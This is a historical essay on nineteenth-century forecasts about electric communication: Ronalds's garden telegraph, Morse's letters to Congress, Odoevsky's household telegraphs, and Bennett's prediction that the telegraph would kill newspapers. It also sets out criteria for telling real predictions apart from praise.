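# What nineteenth-century observers of the telegraph and telephone predicted about networked communication

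## The networks, and what counts as a prediction

Between the 1820s and 1909 electrical communication grew from a laboratory curiosity into a worldwide public service. The telegraph carried written messages by wire, the telephone carried speech, and the first wireless sets appeared towards the end of the period. Inventors, editors, novelists, investors and engineers wrote down what they expected next. Some of their expectations were modest and technical, such as speech between distant cities, and others were sweeping. Elon University's *1830s – 1860s: Telegraph*, a page of history and period quotations, lists world peace and the end of newspapers among the hopes and fears of the 1850s. These people were trying to judge a network's future from its early versions, and anyone who reasons from today's AI systems to future ones faces a similar problem.

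This section starts with what telegraph and telephone equipment could do at the time, because it is easy to judge an old forecast unfairly without knowing that.

### Towers, wires and cables

The word "telegraph" predates the electric telegraph. In 1791 the Frenchman Claude Chappe sent a message ten miles using a telescope, a clock, a codebook and black and white panels, and called the invention the *télégraphe*, or far writer, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*. By 1799 Chappe's towers, each with movable arms on top, stood across France. Field's *Communications*, a chapter of the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, describes how this optical telegraph worked. Two men at each station pointed telescopes in opposite directions along the line. When the neighbouring tower moved its arms, they copied the new position, and the next tower copied theirs.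 The code had 98 basic signals, so a pair of signals gave about 9,600 combinations (98 × 98), enough for a codebook of over 8,000 entries.

Harlow (1936), in *Old Wires and New Waves*, begins the story with beacon fires, which could report only one fact agreed beforehand, such as the fall of Troy. In good weather, Chappe's operators could send detailed text from Paris to Marseilles in about an hour and a half. Fog stopped the service, and it never worked properly at night.

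An electric telegraph needs a battery, a wire, a key and a receiver. The battery drives a current along the wire. In the system of the American painter Samuel Morse, the current returned through the ground, so one wire was enough. The key is a hand-operated switch that completes the circuit when pressed and breaks it when released. At the far end, the current runs through an electromagnet, a coil around an iron core that attracts iron only while current flows. Each press of the key therefore pulls down a small iron lever. A short press makes a dot, a press three times as long makes a dash, and pauses separate letters and words. On Morse's line of 1844, the lever marked a strip of paper with a pencil. From 1856 operators listened to the clicks instead, which unexpectedly proved faster.

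An electric current weakens as the wire gets longer, and Morse's first apparatus had a range of forty or fifty feet. *Telegraph Systems*, a history for insulator collectors, recounts that Morse and the chemistry teacher Leonard Gale used a better electromagnet to send signals through ten miles of wire wound on reels. Longer distances required a relay, an electromagnet sensitive enough to respond to the weakened current. Its lever closes a switch in a second circuit with a fresh battery, which repeats the same dots and dashes at full strength. Clerks often did the same job by hand, writing a message down and keying it again onto the next line. Nonnenmacher notes that a telegram from Boston to St. Louis around 1850 might cross the wires of five companies, and that no company took the blame when it arrived garbled.

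A bare wire is useless under the sea because salt water conducts electricity. Engineers insulated the first cable from England to France in 1851 with gutta-percha, a tree latex. Long cables turned out to have another problem. The copper core, the insulation and the water outside together store electric charge, so a pulse has to charge the cable before much of it emerges at the far end. A sharp dot therefore arrives late and smeared. This effect, called signal retardation, limits the speed of a cable because pulses run together if an operator keys them too quickly.

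### The telephone and the exchange

A telegraph current is either on or off, while a telephone current flows throughout the call and varies in strength with the vibrations of the speaker's voice. The voice shakes a thin plate called the diaphragm. In Alexander Graham Bell's early sets, the moving diaphragm itself generated the current in a coil beside a magnet. In Thomas Edison's later transmitter, it squeezed granules of carbon, which changed how easily a battery's current could pass. In the receiver, the varying current moves a second diaphragm, which sets the air vibrating.

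Bell first transmitted speech by telephone on 10 March 1876. Advertisements in 1877 stressed that the telephone needed no skilled operator and carried 100 to 200 words a minute, compared with 15 to 20 for a Morse instrument. Not needing an operator probably mattered more. Few households had ever had a telegraph, and messenger boys brought their telegrams, but they could keep a telephone in the hall.

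The earliest telephones joined two fixed points, so their users could call only each other. An exchange is a central office where an operator can connect any subscriber's line to any other's, so ten subscribers need ten lines instead of the forty-five it would take to link every pair directly. The caller signals the office and names the person wanted, and the operator rings that person and joins the two lines with a cord. The first commercial exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, on 28 January 1878, according to Purple Motes' *opex per phone fell 4% per year, 1880 to 1916* (2010).

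Histories disagree about how far a telephone line could carry a voice. ETHW's *Western Union*, an article on an engineering-history site, gives a range of a few hundred miles by about 1890. Field puts the effective limit at thirty miles until engineers began inserting loading coils after tests in 1900. These were metal rings, wound with the line's own wire, that reduced fading and distortion. Field may be referring to ordinary wire. Doubling the range required copper wire with four times the cross-section, so a long line before 1900 may have been possible but very expensive.

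### Dates and scale

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1791 | Chappe sends a visual message ten miles |
| 1800 | Alessandro Volta's battery supplies a steady current |
| 1820 | Hans Christian Ørsted finds that a current deflects a magnetised needle |
| 1837 | Charles Wheatstone patents a needle telegraph in England |
| 1844 | Morse opens the line between Washington and Baltimore |
| 1851 | A submarine cable joins England and France |
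| 1858 | The first Atlantic cable carries messages, then fails |
| 1861 | A telegraph line reaches San Francisco from the East |
| 1866 | A lasting Atlantic cable opens; Western Union absorbs its last two large American rivals |
| 1876 | Bell transmits speech |
| 1878 | The New Haven exchange opens |
| 1896 | Guglielmo Marconi sends Morse code two miles without wires |
| 1901 | Marconi, in Newfoundland, receives a wireless signal from Cornwall |

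Western Union dominated American telegraphy from 1866. Ten years later it had more than 7,000 offices and 185,000 miles of wire, by the count in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. It carried 18.7 million messages in 1876 and 63.2 million in 1900, according to FRED's *Number of Messages Sent, Western Union Telegraph Company for United States*. Its wire had passed a million miles by 1903, as Chest of Books' *Mileage Of Lines And Wires Number Of Offices And Traffic* records, though the company had bought some of that mileage along with two competitors in 1881. The average message cost $1.09 in 1867 and about 30 cents at the end of the century. (Field reckons that falling prices in general account for about half of the drop.)

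Even so, 63 million messages is less than one a year for each American. The telegraph in the United States remained mostly a business tool, which Field attributes to Western Union's rates. Britain, where the Post Office ran the telegraph, had roughly half the population but sent 90.4 million telegrams in 1902, compared with Western Union's 69.4 million, according to Statistics Canada's *Telegraphs in the Principal Countries of the World*. A forecast that ordinary families would telegraph each other could therefore seem fairly sensible in London and fanciful in New York, even though both cities had the same equipment.

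Americans had about 3,000 telephones in service at the end of 1877, about 10,000 by the middle of 1878 and, according to Elon University's companion page on the telephone, almost 49,000 around 1880. Purple Motes quotes the 1880 census report, which described a business that rose within one year from "little or nothing" to "one of the great interests of the country". For 1900, Elon University gives nearly 600,000 telephones in Bell's own system, while PBS's *Telephones* gives 1.35 million lines for the whole country, including those of the independent companies that had competed with Bell since its patents expired in 1893 and 1894. That was 18 lines for every thousand people, and they carried almost 8 million calls a day.

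Nonnenmacher puts local calls at 97 per cent of the telephone's business in 1900. The telephone did displace the telegraph between cities in the following decades, but a writer who predicted this in 1900 was going against nearly all the evidence of how people used telephones.

Later networks added several things that no subscriber had in 1900. Digital networks carry everything as numbers, so the same line can take speech, text or pictures. Émile Baudot's telegraph code of 1874, with five on-or-off units to a letter, was already digital in this sense. Packet switching, which the first four computers of the future internet used in 1969, splits a message into addressed pieces that may travel by different routes, whereas a telephone call holds one circuit open even when nobody is speaking. Computers at the ends of the line, in place of a person at a key or a mouthpiece, let users store and search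 what arrives and have a machine reply. The World Wide Web of the early 1990s let anyone with a connection publish to everyone else who had one. Cellular telephones, on sale in Chicago from 1983, freed callers from a fixed location. Few of the internet's builders expected personal messages to become its main early use, and Field thinks the US Defense Department would most likely have refused to fund the network had it known.

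### Sorting predictions from praise

A prediction is a statement about a future state of communication that a reader can later judge true or false. Much of the most quotable writing on the telegraph doesn't meet this definition. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables* (1851), a character calls the globe a vast brain "instinct with intelligence". The line may remind a modern reader of the internet, but it is a metaphor, because no one could name an event that would have proved it false. Praise and advertising don't count either, unless they contain a checkable claim.

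The text also has to date from the period. William Orton, the president of Western Union, supposedly turned down Bell's patents in 1876 by asking what use the company could make of "an electrical toy". Field takes the remark from Herbert Casson's 1910 history of the telephone, and American Heritage reports only that Orton "is said to have" made it. Without a known source from the time, the remark is an apocryphal quotation. It is not evidence of what people expected in 1876, though it may be good evidence about later storytellers.

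A prediction also deserves more credit if it has a deadline, because an undated one can come true but can hardly ever fail. Bell tried to telephone across the Atlantic cable in 1877 and failed. Regular telephone service to Europe began in 1927, by radio, and a telephone cable followed in 1956. Someone who wrote in 1877 that people would one day talk across the ocean would have looked mistaken for fifty years before being proved right.

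Forecasts by people with money at stake need a note saying so. When Bell and two backers, Gardiner Hubbard and Thomas Sanders, organised their first company, each took 30 per cent of the shares, so a glowing forecast from any of them was also a sales pitch. Such a forecast may still be right, since the owners of a patent often know the device better than anyone else, but their optimism is weaker evidence than the same optimism from a bystander. A forecast against the author's interest is worth a second look.

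Predictions also differ in subject. A forecast of function concerns what the equipment will be able to do, such as carry speech between cities. A forecast of organisation concerns who will run the network and how they will connect and sell it. A forecast of effect concerns what the network will do to society, such as end wars or close newspapers. An engineer can settle a forecast of function by trying the equipment, and historians can usually settle a forecast of organisation from company records. Forecasts of effect are harder to settle because historians still argue about what the telephone caused. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a communications scholar at MIT who later scored the telephone forecasts systematically, remarked that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

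Suppose an editor in New Haven had printed this in March 1879 (the editor and the passage are both invented):

> The telephone is the crown of our century and makes one hearth of the whole Republic. Within thirty years a man in New York will talk with a man in San Francisco, a single company will own every telephone in the land, and the daily newspaper will be no more.

A surviving copy of the 1879 newspaper would show that the passage is authentic. If it first appeared in a company history of 1910, it should be excluded. The opening sentence doesn't count as a prediction because it is only metaphorical praise. The rest of the passage makes three predictions, all for 1909 at the latest. If the editor held shares in the local exchange, the first two served the editor's financial interests. The third went against the interests of the newspaper business, which is some reason to think it sincere.

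The three forecasts need to be judged separately. The forecast of function was right about the ability but wrong about the date, since the line from New York to San Francisco opened in January 1915 and could carry one conversation at a time. The forecast of organisation failed once the patents expired and independent companies strung their own wires. The forecast of effect can be checked against the circulation of American daily newspapers, which rose from 3.5 million in 1880 to more than 15 million in 1900.

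## Predictions made before any public electric network, 1816 to 1844

People writing about electric communication before 1844 had much less to observe than an editor in New Haven in 1879, who could visit a working telephone exchange. The earlier writers had laboratory apparatus, a few experimental lines and, by about 1840, some wires along English railways. They also had the post and the optical telegraph, whose faults were well known.

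### A telegraph in a garden

In 1816 Francis Ronalds strung eight miles of iron wire back and forth between two wooden frames in his family's garden at Hammersmith, near London. He wanted to test whether an electric signal would be delayed over that distance, and found no noticeable delay. He also laid a second line, about 160 metres long, in glass tubes in a trench.

In *The bicentennial of Francis Ronalds's electric telegraph*, Beverley Ronalds (2016), a member of the inventor's family, explains how the telegraph worked. Francis Ronalds used static electricity because batteries of the time ran down quickly. A machine kept the wire charged, and at each end two light balls carrying the same charge repelled each other and hung apart. Beside them, a clock turned a brass disc marked with letters and digits behind a plate with a slit that showed one division at a time. The clocks at the two ends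 kept the same time. When the right letter appeared, the sender briefly connected the wire to the ground. The balls at the far end dropped, and the recipient wrote down the letter showing there. With a codebook, the sender could use three digits to pick one of 1,000 ready-made messages instead of spelling everything out.

On 11 July 1816 Ronalds offered to demonstrate his telegraph to Lord Melville, who headed the Admiralty. On 5 August John Barrow, the Admiralty's secretary, who had not seen the apparatus, replied that "telegraphs of any kind are now wholly unnecessary" and that the Admiralty would adopt none other than the semaphore already in use. Ronalds took it calmly, remarking that telegraphs "have long been great bores at the Admiralty". Most of Barrow's reply is not a prediction, though it has become a stock example of official blindness. The long war with France had ended the year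 before, and he was describing what the Admiralty needed "now". Only the refusal to adopt another system concerns the future, and it was mainly a statement of the Admiralty's own policy.

Ronalds's own expectations appeared in a booklet of 1823. Why, it asked, should kings not hold councils at Brighton with their ministers in London? Why should the government not govern at Portsmouth almost as promptly as in Downing Street? Why should defaulters escape under cover of fog, and why should separated lovers put up with "those dilatory tormentors, pens, ink, paper, and posts"? Then came the line that later writers quote most: "Let us have electrical conversazione offices, communicating with each other all over the kingdom". (A conversazione was a social gathering for learned talk.)

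These questions and this wish each imply something the system could do, so a later reader can check them. The Victorian historian J. J. Fahie did so in *A History of Electric Telegraphy to the Year 1837* (2018), a digital copy of a nineteenth-century book. By Fahie's time, wires joined the royal residences to Downing Street, the Admiralty and War Office had their own telegraphs, and an early line had helped the police catch a murderer named Tawell. Fahie also thought love telegrams were gradually replacing love letters, but he gave no figures, and this claim is harder to believe. The "offices" were a good guess about how the system would be organised, since most people did use the telegraph by going to an office or sending someone there, although the service they got was closer to a fast letter than to a conversation.

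Ronalds deserves more credit for a less quotable passage, in which he warned that a long buried wire might behave like the inner coating of a Leyden jar, the glass jar in which experimenters stored electric charge. The wire would then keep some of its charge and make the signal less sudden. He had worked out this effect, known as signal retardation, from first principles some thirty years before engineers met it in long cables. He predicted how the line would function and explained why, even though the prediction counted against the scheme he was promoting. The telegraph engineer Latimer Clark, who had studied the effect in the 1850s, wrote to Ronalds in 1861 that the booklet had "distinctly foretold" it.

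Ronalds also expected vandals and breakages. He wrote of the vandals, "hang them if you can catch them, damn them if you cannot". To deal with breakages, the booklet recommended two or more separate lines, with testing posts about every two and a half miles. Once watchmen had found the faulty stretch, an engineer would open it at the middle, find which half was faulty, and repeat the test on that half. Ronalds estimated that ten halvings would bring the engineer within about three yards of the fault, though four is more accurate. Telegraph companies later used spare lines and testing posts of this kind.

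In 1824 Egerton Smith, a Liverpool editor, saw a stage magician send a signal down one of twenty-four wires to tell the musicians which tune a spectator had secretly picked. Smith realised that twenty-four wires to London could spell out a message within about a minute, but thought the trouble and expense "would outbalance all its advantages". He was probably right about twenty-four wires. In 1825 a correspondent of the *Mechanics' Magazine* proposed signalling by electric shocks, over 10,000 miles if necessary. The first shock would pass through the night officer's elbows to wake him.

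The most sweeping prediction of the period is also the most poorly documented. The electrical experimenter Andrew Crosse supposedly predicted in 1816 that electricity would carry thoughts instantly to "the uttermost ends of the earth". Fahie took the words from a memoir of Crosse published in 1857, when telegraph lines already crossed much of Europe and America. Crosse may well have said it, but a memoir written forty years later can't prove that he did.

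### The Treasury's question

In February 1837 the US House of Representatives asked the Treasury whether the country should have "a system of telegraphs". Treasury Secretary Levi Woodbury sent a circular to customs collectors, commanders of revenue cutters and others. According to Invention & Technology's *Morse, Samuel F. B* (2010), he received eighteen responses, and seventeen assumed an optical telegraph worked by human muscle. The total is slightly uncertain because Woodbury's report numbers the circular 1 and the attachments 2 to 18, which makes seventeen attachments.

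The exception was Samuel Morse. *The American Electro Magnetic Telegraph* (1845) reprints his reply of 27 September 1837 and most of the official papers, though its author, Alfred Vail, was Morse's partner, and the selection is sympathetic to him. Morse objected that optical telegraphs "are useless the greater part of the time" because of fog and darkness. He predicted that an electric telegraph would work at any hour and in any weather, keep a written record, preserve secrecy and take up so little space that it could stand in any house. By then his machine had recorded five words a minute over half a mile.

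Morse devoted much of his reply to comparing the telegraph with the mail. He argued that everyone already accepted that faster mail benefited the public, so the only open question was which system was fastest and cheapest. He also expected enough demand that the telegraph "would have but little rest day or night". Woodbury's report to Congress favoured a telegraph system, probably under the Post Office, but did not choose a kind.

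### "One neighborhood of the whole country"

Morse took the apparatus to Washington early in 1838 and showed it to the House Committee on Commerce. He then wrote to its chairman, Francis O. J. Smith. Later accounts sometimes misdate this letter, but Vail prints it in full under the date 15 February 1838.

In the letter, Morse asked for a trial over a hundred miles, arguing that if no insurmountable obstacle appeared in that distance, there was no reason to expect one in a thousand miles or ten thousand. He predicted that wires would soon run across the country like nerves, spreading news "with the speed of thought" and "making, in fact, *one neighborhood* of the whole country".

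In the same letter, Morse warned that the telegraph would become "an instrument of immense power, to be wielded for good or for evil". A company of speculators with a monopoly might enrich itself while bankrupting thousands, a fear that Vail and the politician Henry Clay later shared. A government with sole control might also do "vast mischief". Morse proposed dividing control. The federal government would hold the sole right to the telegraph, run a line for its own business, and sell licences, under rules it set, to any company that wanted to build between two points. Competition would restrain the companies, and neither they nor the government could interfere with the other's messages.

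Smith's committee reported on 6 April 1838. Its members wrote that it would be presumptuous to calculate the invention's full usefulness at this stage, but they forecast "a revolution unsurpassed in moral grandeur". They predicted that distance between the states would vanish for purposes of information, and that the citizen would "reduce to daily and familiar use" something close to the divine attribute of ubiquity. They went further than Morse on control and wanted the government alone to have the right to regulate the telegraph. They recommended $30,000 for a fifty-mile test.

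| Claim | Kind of forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The telegraph will work at night and in fog (Morse, 1837) | Function | True |
| Only the intended recipient will learn the message (Morse, 1837) | Function | False unless the sender used a private code, since clerks handled the text |
| If a hundred miles works, ten thousand will (Morse, 1838) | Function | True on land with relays; long sea cables slowed the signals |
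| Wires will soon cover the country (Morse, 1838) | Organisation | True; they reached San Francisco in 1861 |
| A private monopoly might abuse its power (Morse, 1838) | Organisation and effect | Western Union dominated from 1866; nobody has tied thousands of bankruptcies to it |
| The country will become one neighbourhood (Morse, 1838) | Effect | Partly true for news and business; few households telegraphed |
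| Citizens will use the power daily (the committee, 1838) | Effect | False for the telegraph; Western Union carried less than one message per American in 1900 |

The table omits Morse's licensing scheme because it was a proposal that Congress never tried. Its logic was sound enough, since Morse saw that control of the wires would matter as much as their speed. Few other writers of the 1830s considered who would control them.

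Morse and three partners owned the patent and were asking Congress to pay for the trial, and Smith became a part-owner in the same year. Even the warnings in Morse's letter about the danger of leaving the telegraph to speculators gave the government a reason to buy it first.

### Doubts, and some arithmetic

The committee believed that everyone who had seen the machine admired it "without a dissenting doubt", but Congress gave no money for five years. Some doubts were technical. Examiners from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia endorsed the telegraph in February 1838, but warned that protecting miles of wire would be very expensive. They also reported that others questioned over what distance an ordinary battery would work.

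Association with less credible inventions also made people doubt the telegraph. Joseph Henry, the Princeton physicist whose work on electromagnets had made long lines possible, told Morse in February 1842 that many people associated it with "the various chimerical projects constantly presented to the public", especially schemes for electric motors. Henry thought the motors were premature but the telegraph was ready, because the science it needed already existed. His distinction was sound, but making it required specialist knowledge. When the House debated funding for the telegraph in February 1843, Cave Johnson of Tennessee mockingly proposed spending half the money on mesmerism, the supposed healing force of "animal magnetism". The appropriation passed narrowly.

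Morse had tried to settle both kinds of doubt in a letter of December 1842. In experiments on up to 33 miles of wire, the weight an electromagnet could hold fell over the first ten miles but did not visibly fall further. Morse concluded that a small battery would work "at any distance". His inference was wrong, but relays made the telegraph work over long distances, as he had forecast.

Morse also forecast revenue in the letter. At 12 signs a minute for 18 hours a day, one wire could carry 12,960 signs. He proposed a charge of one cent a sign for the first hundred miles and half a cent for each hundred after that, which comes to eight cents a sign from New York to New Orleans. A full day's traffic would earn about $1,037, or over $300,000 a year. This assumes the line is never idle, which Morse defended by pointing out that railways and steamboats had led thousands of people to travel who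 had never thought of leaving home. His speed estimate turned out to be far too low. Vail noted that by 1845 the instrument could send 98 signs a minute.

A second House committee, reporting that same month, made the smaller prediction that the telegraph would relieve people's anxiety about the health of distant friends. Morse reported such a case in June 1844, days after the Baltimore line opened. A Washington family had heard a rumour that a relative had died violently in Baltimore. They inquired by wire and learned within ten minutes that the rumour was false.

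### Odoevsky's household telegraphs

Prince Vladimir Odoevsky, a Russian writer with a wide knowledge of science, never finished his novel set in the year 4338. Excerpts appeared in 1835 and 1840, and the fullest version in 1926. The novel consists of letters home from a Chinese student visiting Russia, where people have airships, heated air and glass clothing, while a comet approaches the Earth.

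In the fourth letter of Odoevsky's *4338 AD* (English translation by John Kuti, 2013), many households publish their own newspaper. A majordomo takes down what the masters dictate, copies it photographically and sends it to all their acquaintances, weekly or even daily. The newspaper carries news of the family's health, remarks, small inventions and dinner invitations with the menu, and "replaces ordinary correspondence". Magnetic telegraphs also link the houses of people who know each other: "People who live miles apart can use it to speak to each other."

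In this passage, Odoevsky has the majordomo print copies of the household journal and doesn't describe sending them by wire. Modern readers have nevertheless seen blogs and the internet here, and the journal does resemble a blog in who writes it, what goes in and who gets it. The word "speak" is also weak evidence for a telephone, since another English version has "communicate". Odoevsky predicts more clearly in undated notes that "electrical conversations" will replace letters. He returned to the project throughout his life, so he may have written that line after the telegraph opened to the public.

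It is also unclear how much of this Odoevsky meant as a forecast. Zhao (2023), in *The City of the Future in the novels by V.F. Odoevsky*, reads the book as part utopia and part satire, told by an impressionable provincial whose admiration Odoevsky doesn't fully share. The foreword contains one dated prediction, made by a fictional speaker, that flying machines would be in general use before the end of the nineteenth century, and it proved wrong. England's auction of its islands to Russia, described in another of the notes, hasn't happened either.

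Odoevsky correctly predicted that people would communicate by wire from their homes, as they later did by telephone. He did not foresee the telephone exchange, since the wires he describes join only the houses of acquaintances.

### Why conversation, and whose forecasts survive

These people could want a network without having seen one, because lovers, merchants and ministers already wrote to each other and complained of the delay. Imagining messages without delay took no knowledge of electricity, and storytellers had done it long before. A correspondent pointed out in *The Spectator* in August 1847 that Joseph Addison, writing in the original *Spectator* more than a century earlier, had retold an older fable of two friends who correspond at a distance by magic needles. Addison's essay was about the absence of lovers, and Ronalds dwells on the same complaint in his booklet. Henry thought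 the idea of an electric telegraph deserved little credit because it would occur to almost anyone familiar with electricity.

Ronalds imagined offices for everyone, and the House committee imagined daily use by every citizen, before anyone had paid for a mile of public line. Neither could foresee the price. People's desire to talk was a good guide to what they would do once it was cheap, but not to the next fifty years of American telegraphy.

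People searched old books for predictions of technology they already had, so nobody looked for Odoevsky's, which described something else. Ronalds's booklet went back into print in 1871, a year after he was knighted for the telegraph. SF Encyclopedia's *Odoevsky, Vladimir* calls the Russian writer important "mainly in hindsight", with no apparent influence for at least a century. *19th century russian prince predicted* (Jarvik, 2005) relays a report that a blogger drew public attention to his passage about household journals.

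The Treasury inquiry partly avoids this problem, because Woodbury put one question to many people and kept answers that turned out wrong. Only one of the eighteen respondents expected electricity to be used, and that respondent was selling an electric telegraph. It would be unfair to count the other seventeen as failed predictions, because Woodbury had asked what the government should build, and his circular suggested cannon for foggy days and rockets for the night. In 1837 nobody had yet run an electric telegraph across a country, while the French had been sending messages by tower for more than forty years.

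## Land telegraphs from 1844: newspapers, monopoly and haste

In 1845 the US Post Office took over Morse's line between Washington and Baltimore and began selling telegrams. Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse* calls this the world's first electric communication service open to the public for a fee. Some grand forecasts followed, and in 1847 one writer, quoted in *The Telegraph in Nineteenth-Century America*, already credited the telegraph with "producing Harmony among Men and Nations". Newspaper editors had a more pressing worry, because they sold news and the telegraph carried it faster than they could.

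### Bennett and the "mere newspapers"

James Gordon Bennett owned and edited the *New York Herald*. Crouthamel's *Learning Journalism*, a chapter on Bennett's career, puts the *Herald*'s circulation in 1845 at 12,000 and calls it the most popular and profitable daily in the United States. On 17 May 1845 Bennett told his readers that a "great revolution" was approaching and that many newspapers would not survive it.

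In the early 1800s, newspapers mostly copied their news from other papers that came by post. From the late 1820s, the New York papers began racing each other for news with pony expresses and with fast boats that met incoming ships. Bennett agreed to pay one source $500 for every hour by which the *Herald* beat its rivals to European news. A paper that won such a race could sell news that no other paper had, at least for a few hours.

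The telegraph would end these races. News would reach the telegraph office first, and editors would have to wait in line for it with merchants and everyone else. The telegraph company could sell early access to the highest bidder, and merchants could quietly wire prices to each other. By the time a newspaper came out, the people who cared most about its news would already have it. Readers would leave, and advertisers would follow them. Papers that offered only news would die, while those with ideas of their own would do better than before.

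The Economist's *How a new communications technology disrupted America's newspaper industry—in 1845* (2009) and Readex's *Defying Destiny* both set out roughly this reasoning. The words they quote from Bennett mostly give his conclusion, so some of the middle steps may be theirs rather than his. He concluded that the "mere newspapers" must "submit to destiny, and go out of existence", while journalism with "intellect, mind and originality" would be "more influential than ever". In July he added that "the scissors-and-paste journalism of the country will be annihilated".

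Bennett counted the *Herald* among the papers that would survive, so his forecast also promoted his own paper. This was slightly awkward, because the *Herald* also copied items from other papers. According to Crouthamel, its staff in August 1845 clipped enough short items to fill several columns and took the "Latest Intelligence" from the previous evening's mail.

The *Alexandria Gazette*, in Virginia, made a milder forecast than Bennett, who foresaw mass closures of newspapers. The *Gazette* expected the telegraph to deliver the raw news and leave newspapers the work of "examining causes, tracing effects, enlightening the judgments".

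### Why the papers survived

Bennett was right that news would reach the telegraph office first. It was a mistake to think it would then reach the public without a newspaper. In the *Herald*'s basement, 22 men ran four steam presses, and newsboys and dealers waited outside to buy copies. In the next room, six clerks addressed papers to out-of-town subscribers and sorted them by railway, stagecoach and ship. A telegraph office could take down a message from Washington within minutes, but without such staff and equipment it could not get the message to 12,000 people by breakfast. The telegraph replaced the ponies and fast boats, which were the expensive part of the business, and gave newspapers more to print.

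Within a year, Bennett's own paper provided evidence against his prediction. On 7 May 1846 the *Herald* boasted that it had printed the previous day's proceedings of Congress at the same time as the papers in Washington, 220 miles away. The number of US dailies also grew, from 254 in the 1850 census to 387 in the 1860 census, and their combined circulation roughly doubled. These figures rule out a general collapse, but they don't prove that the telegraph helped, because population growth and cheaper printing account for part of the increase.

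In *The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage and Political Participation*, Wang (2023) used data on the telegraph network's growth between 1840 and 1852 to compare places by their distance from a daily newspaper that received telegraphic news. Faster news from Washington raised turnout in presidential elections. Most of those voters had probably never sent a telegram, but they benefited from the telegraph by reading the news it carried in a newspaper.

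The other half of the forecast, that opinion would gain at the expense of news, was no more accurate. Horace Greeley, the editor of the *New York Tribune*, told a British parliamentary committee in 1851 that "the quickest news is the one looked to". When asked whether the leading article therefore had less influence than in England, he agreed, saying that "the telegraphic dispatch is the great point". This is only one editor's testimony, but Greeley was famous for his strong opinions and had no obvious reason to play down their influence.

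Scissors-and-paste journalism also survived in a new form. In 1846 several New York papers agreed to share the cost of reporting the war with Mexico, and they began collecting news from arriving ships together. The arrangement grew into the Associated Press, which sent the same report to many papers at once. Small-town editors who had clipped other people's reporting from the previous day's papers could now print it the day it was sent.

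### Who would control the news

The fear that a telegraph company would hoard the news was reasonable. Steamers from Europe called at Halifax, Nova Scotia, before they reached Boston or New York, so whoever controlled the wire from Halifax could know European prices before anyone else in the United States. *A Very Fierce War*, a history of the lines between New York and Halifax, reprints a January 1850 charge by the *Boston Daily Mail* that F. O. J. Smith planned to put his own people in the Halifax news office and speculate on the news, using ciphers sent ahead of the regular dispatch. According to the newspaper, Smith controlled the wires from Boston to Portland and was trying to get the rest.

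Smith, a former congressman, had chaired the House Committee on Commerce in 1838, and Morse had warned him about almost exactly this scheme in the letter of that February. The *Daily Mail* was accusing an opponent, so its claim doesn't prove that Smith had such a plan.

Newspapers had some power of their own because they sent so many words. Daniel Craig, who gathered news at Halifax for the press, maintained that investors built the lines from Nova Scotia to Boston only because they counted on newspapers as customers. As early as April 1847, The Charter Oak's *Telegraph Lines and the Press* mentioned companies setting aside a wire for the press. Telegraph companies tried once or twice to run their own news services, but their operators were poor reporters.

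The Economist concludes that the fear of a news monopoly was "unfounded", which seems too generous. The Associated Press reduced competition among its members. From 1867 it also had an agreement with Western Union that gave it favourable terms and kept its members from using rival telegraph companies. Control of the news became concentrated, but newspapers held a large share of it. Merchants also got their early news. The economic historian Bakker lists businesspeople among the news agencies' first major customers. They continued to read newspapers as well.

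### Did the internet prove Bennett right?

Readex ends its account by saying that Bennett "has been belatedly proved right", because the internet is now destroying the newspaper. The Economist makes the same point on the condition that paper editions die. The two articles share so much of their wording that they amount to one opinion. American newspapers were losing many jobs around that time. The New York Review of Books, citing a blog's count, put the losses at 15,974 in 2008 and another 10,000 in the first half of 2009.

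Even so, Bennett should not get the credit. He was forecasting what the telegraph would do to the newspapers of 1845, and he was wrong if it took a different invention and another century and a half to kill them. The mechanism is also different. As Readex points out, the internet takes news all the way to the reader, which the telegraph could not do. Shirky (2009), in *Newspapers and thinking the unthinkable*, argued that the internet had broken the newspapers' whole business model, with no general model to replace it. That is a larger claim than Bennett's, which spared papers that offered commentary, whereas the jobs lost in 2008 and 2009 included those of columnists.

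Newspaper circulation worldwide rose by 6 per cent between 2005 and 2009, according to The Economist's *Back to the coffee house*, with strong demand in India, but readership in rich countries fell sharply.

Bennett's editorial implies that if a new medium brings news directly to readers, papers that only pass news along are in danger. That principle was roughly right and has held up well, but it didn't fit the telegraph.

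### The Postmaster General's sums

Cave Johnson, the congressman who had mocked Morse's grant in 1843, became Postmaster General in 1845 and took charge of the telegraph. His predecessor, Charles Wickliffe, had been so sure it would fail that he left it out of two annual reports. Congress voted $8,000 to maintain the line. According to the postal history *Telegraph*, Morse offered it to the government for $100,000 at the end of 1845.

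Johnson opposed the purchase. He reported that he was not convinced the line could earn back its costs "under any rate of postage that could be adopted". This was an expression of doubt, though later writers have treated it as a flat prediction that the telegraph would never pay. Still, by extending his doubt to "any rate", Johnson went well beyond the evidence of a single line in its first year.

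The line between Washington and Baltimore was also an unusually bad one to judge the telegraph by. The cities are 40 miles apart and already had excellent mail, so few people would pay extra to save a few hours. Nobody had expected the line to cover its costs, according to Invention & Technology. The telegraph's advantage over the mail grew with distance, and a telegram from New York to New Orleans would save a week or more. Morse and Smith twice asked Congress for money to extend the line to New York, where it might have done better, but Congress refused both times.

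Private companies then built the network into a substantial, profitable industry. In *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*, written in December 1873, Western Union's president, William Orton, estimated that the country's telegraph companies were worth at least $50 million on the market by 1872. Orton had a reason to estimate high, because the government was considering a purchase. The Postmaster General, John Creswell, thought that an equally large new system would cost only $11.88 million.

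### Private control and its results

In the same 1845 report, Johnson still warned that such a powerful instrument could not safely be left to private individuals outside the control of the law. In his letter's history of the government's dealings with the telegraph, Orton quotes Johnson on the revenue but omits this warning, an omission that served Western Union's interests.

Many people shared Johnson's worry. Henry Clay, the Whig candidate for president in 1844, wrote to Alfred Vail that private owners would be able to monopolise information, and wanted the government to have exclusive control. Vail, who as Morse's partner stood to gain from a government purchase, printed a House committee's argument on the title page of his 1845 book that the Post Office should adopt the telegraph for the same reason it had moved the mail from horses to steam. In the debate record quoted by Elon University,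 Senator George McDuffie of South Carolina also feared that secret messages might harm merchants who didn't receive them, but he doubted that the Constitution allowed Congress to build a telegraph at all.

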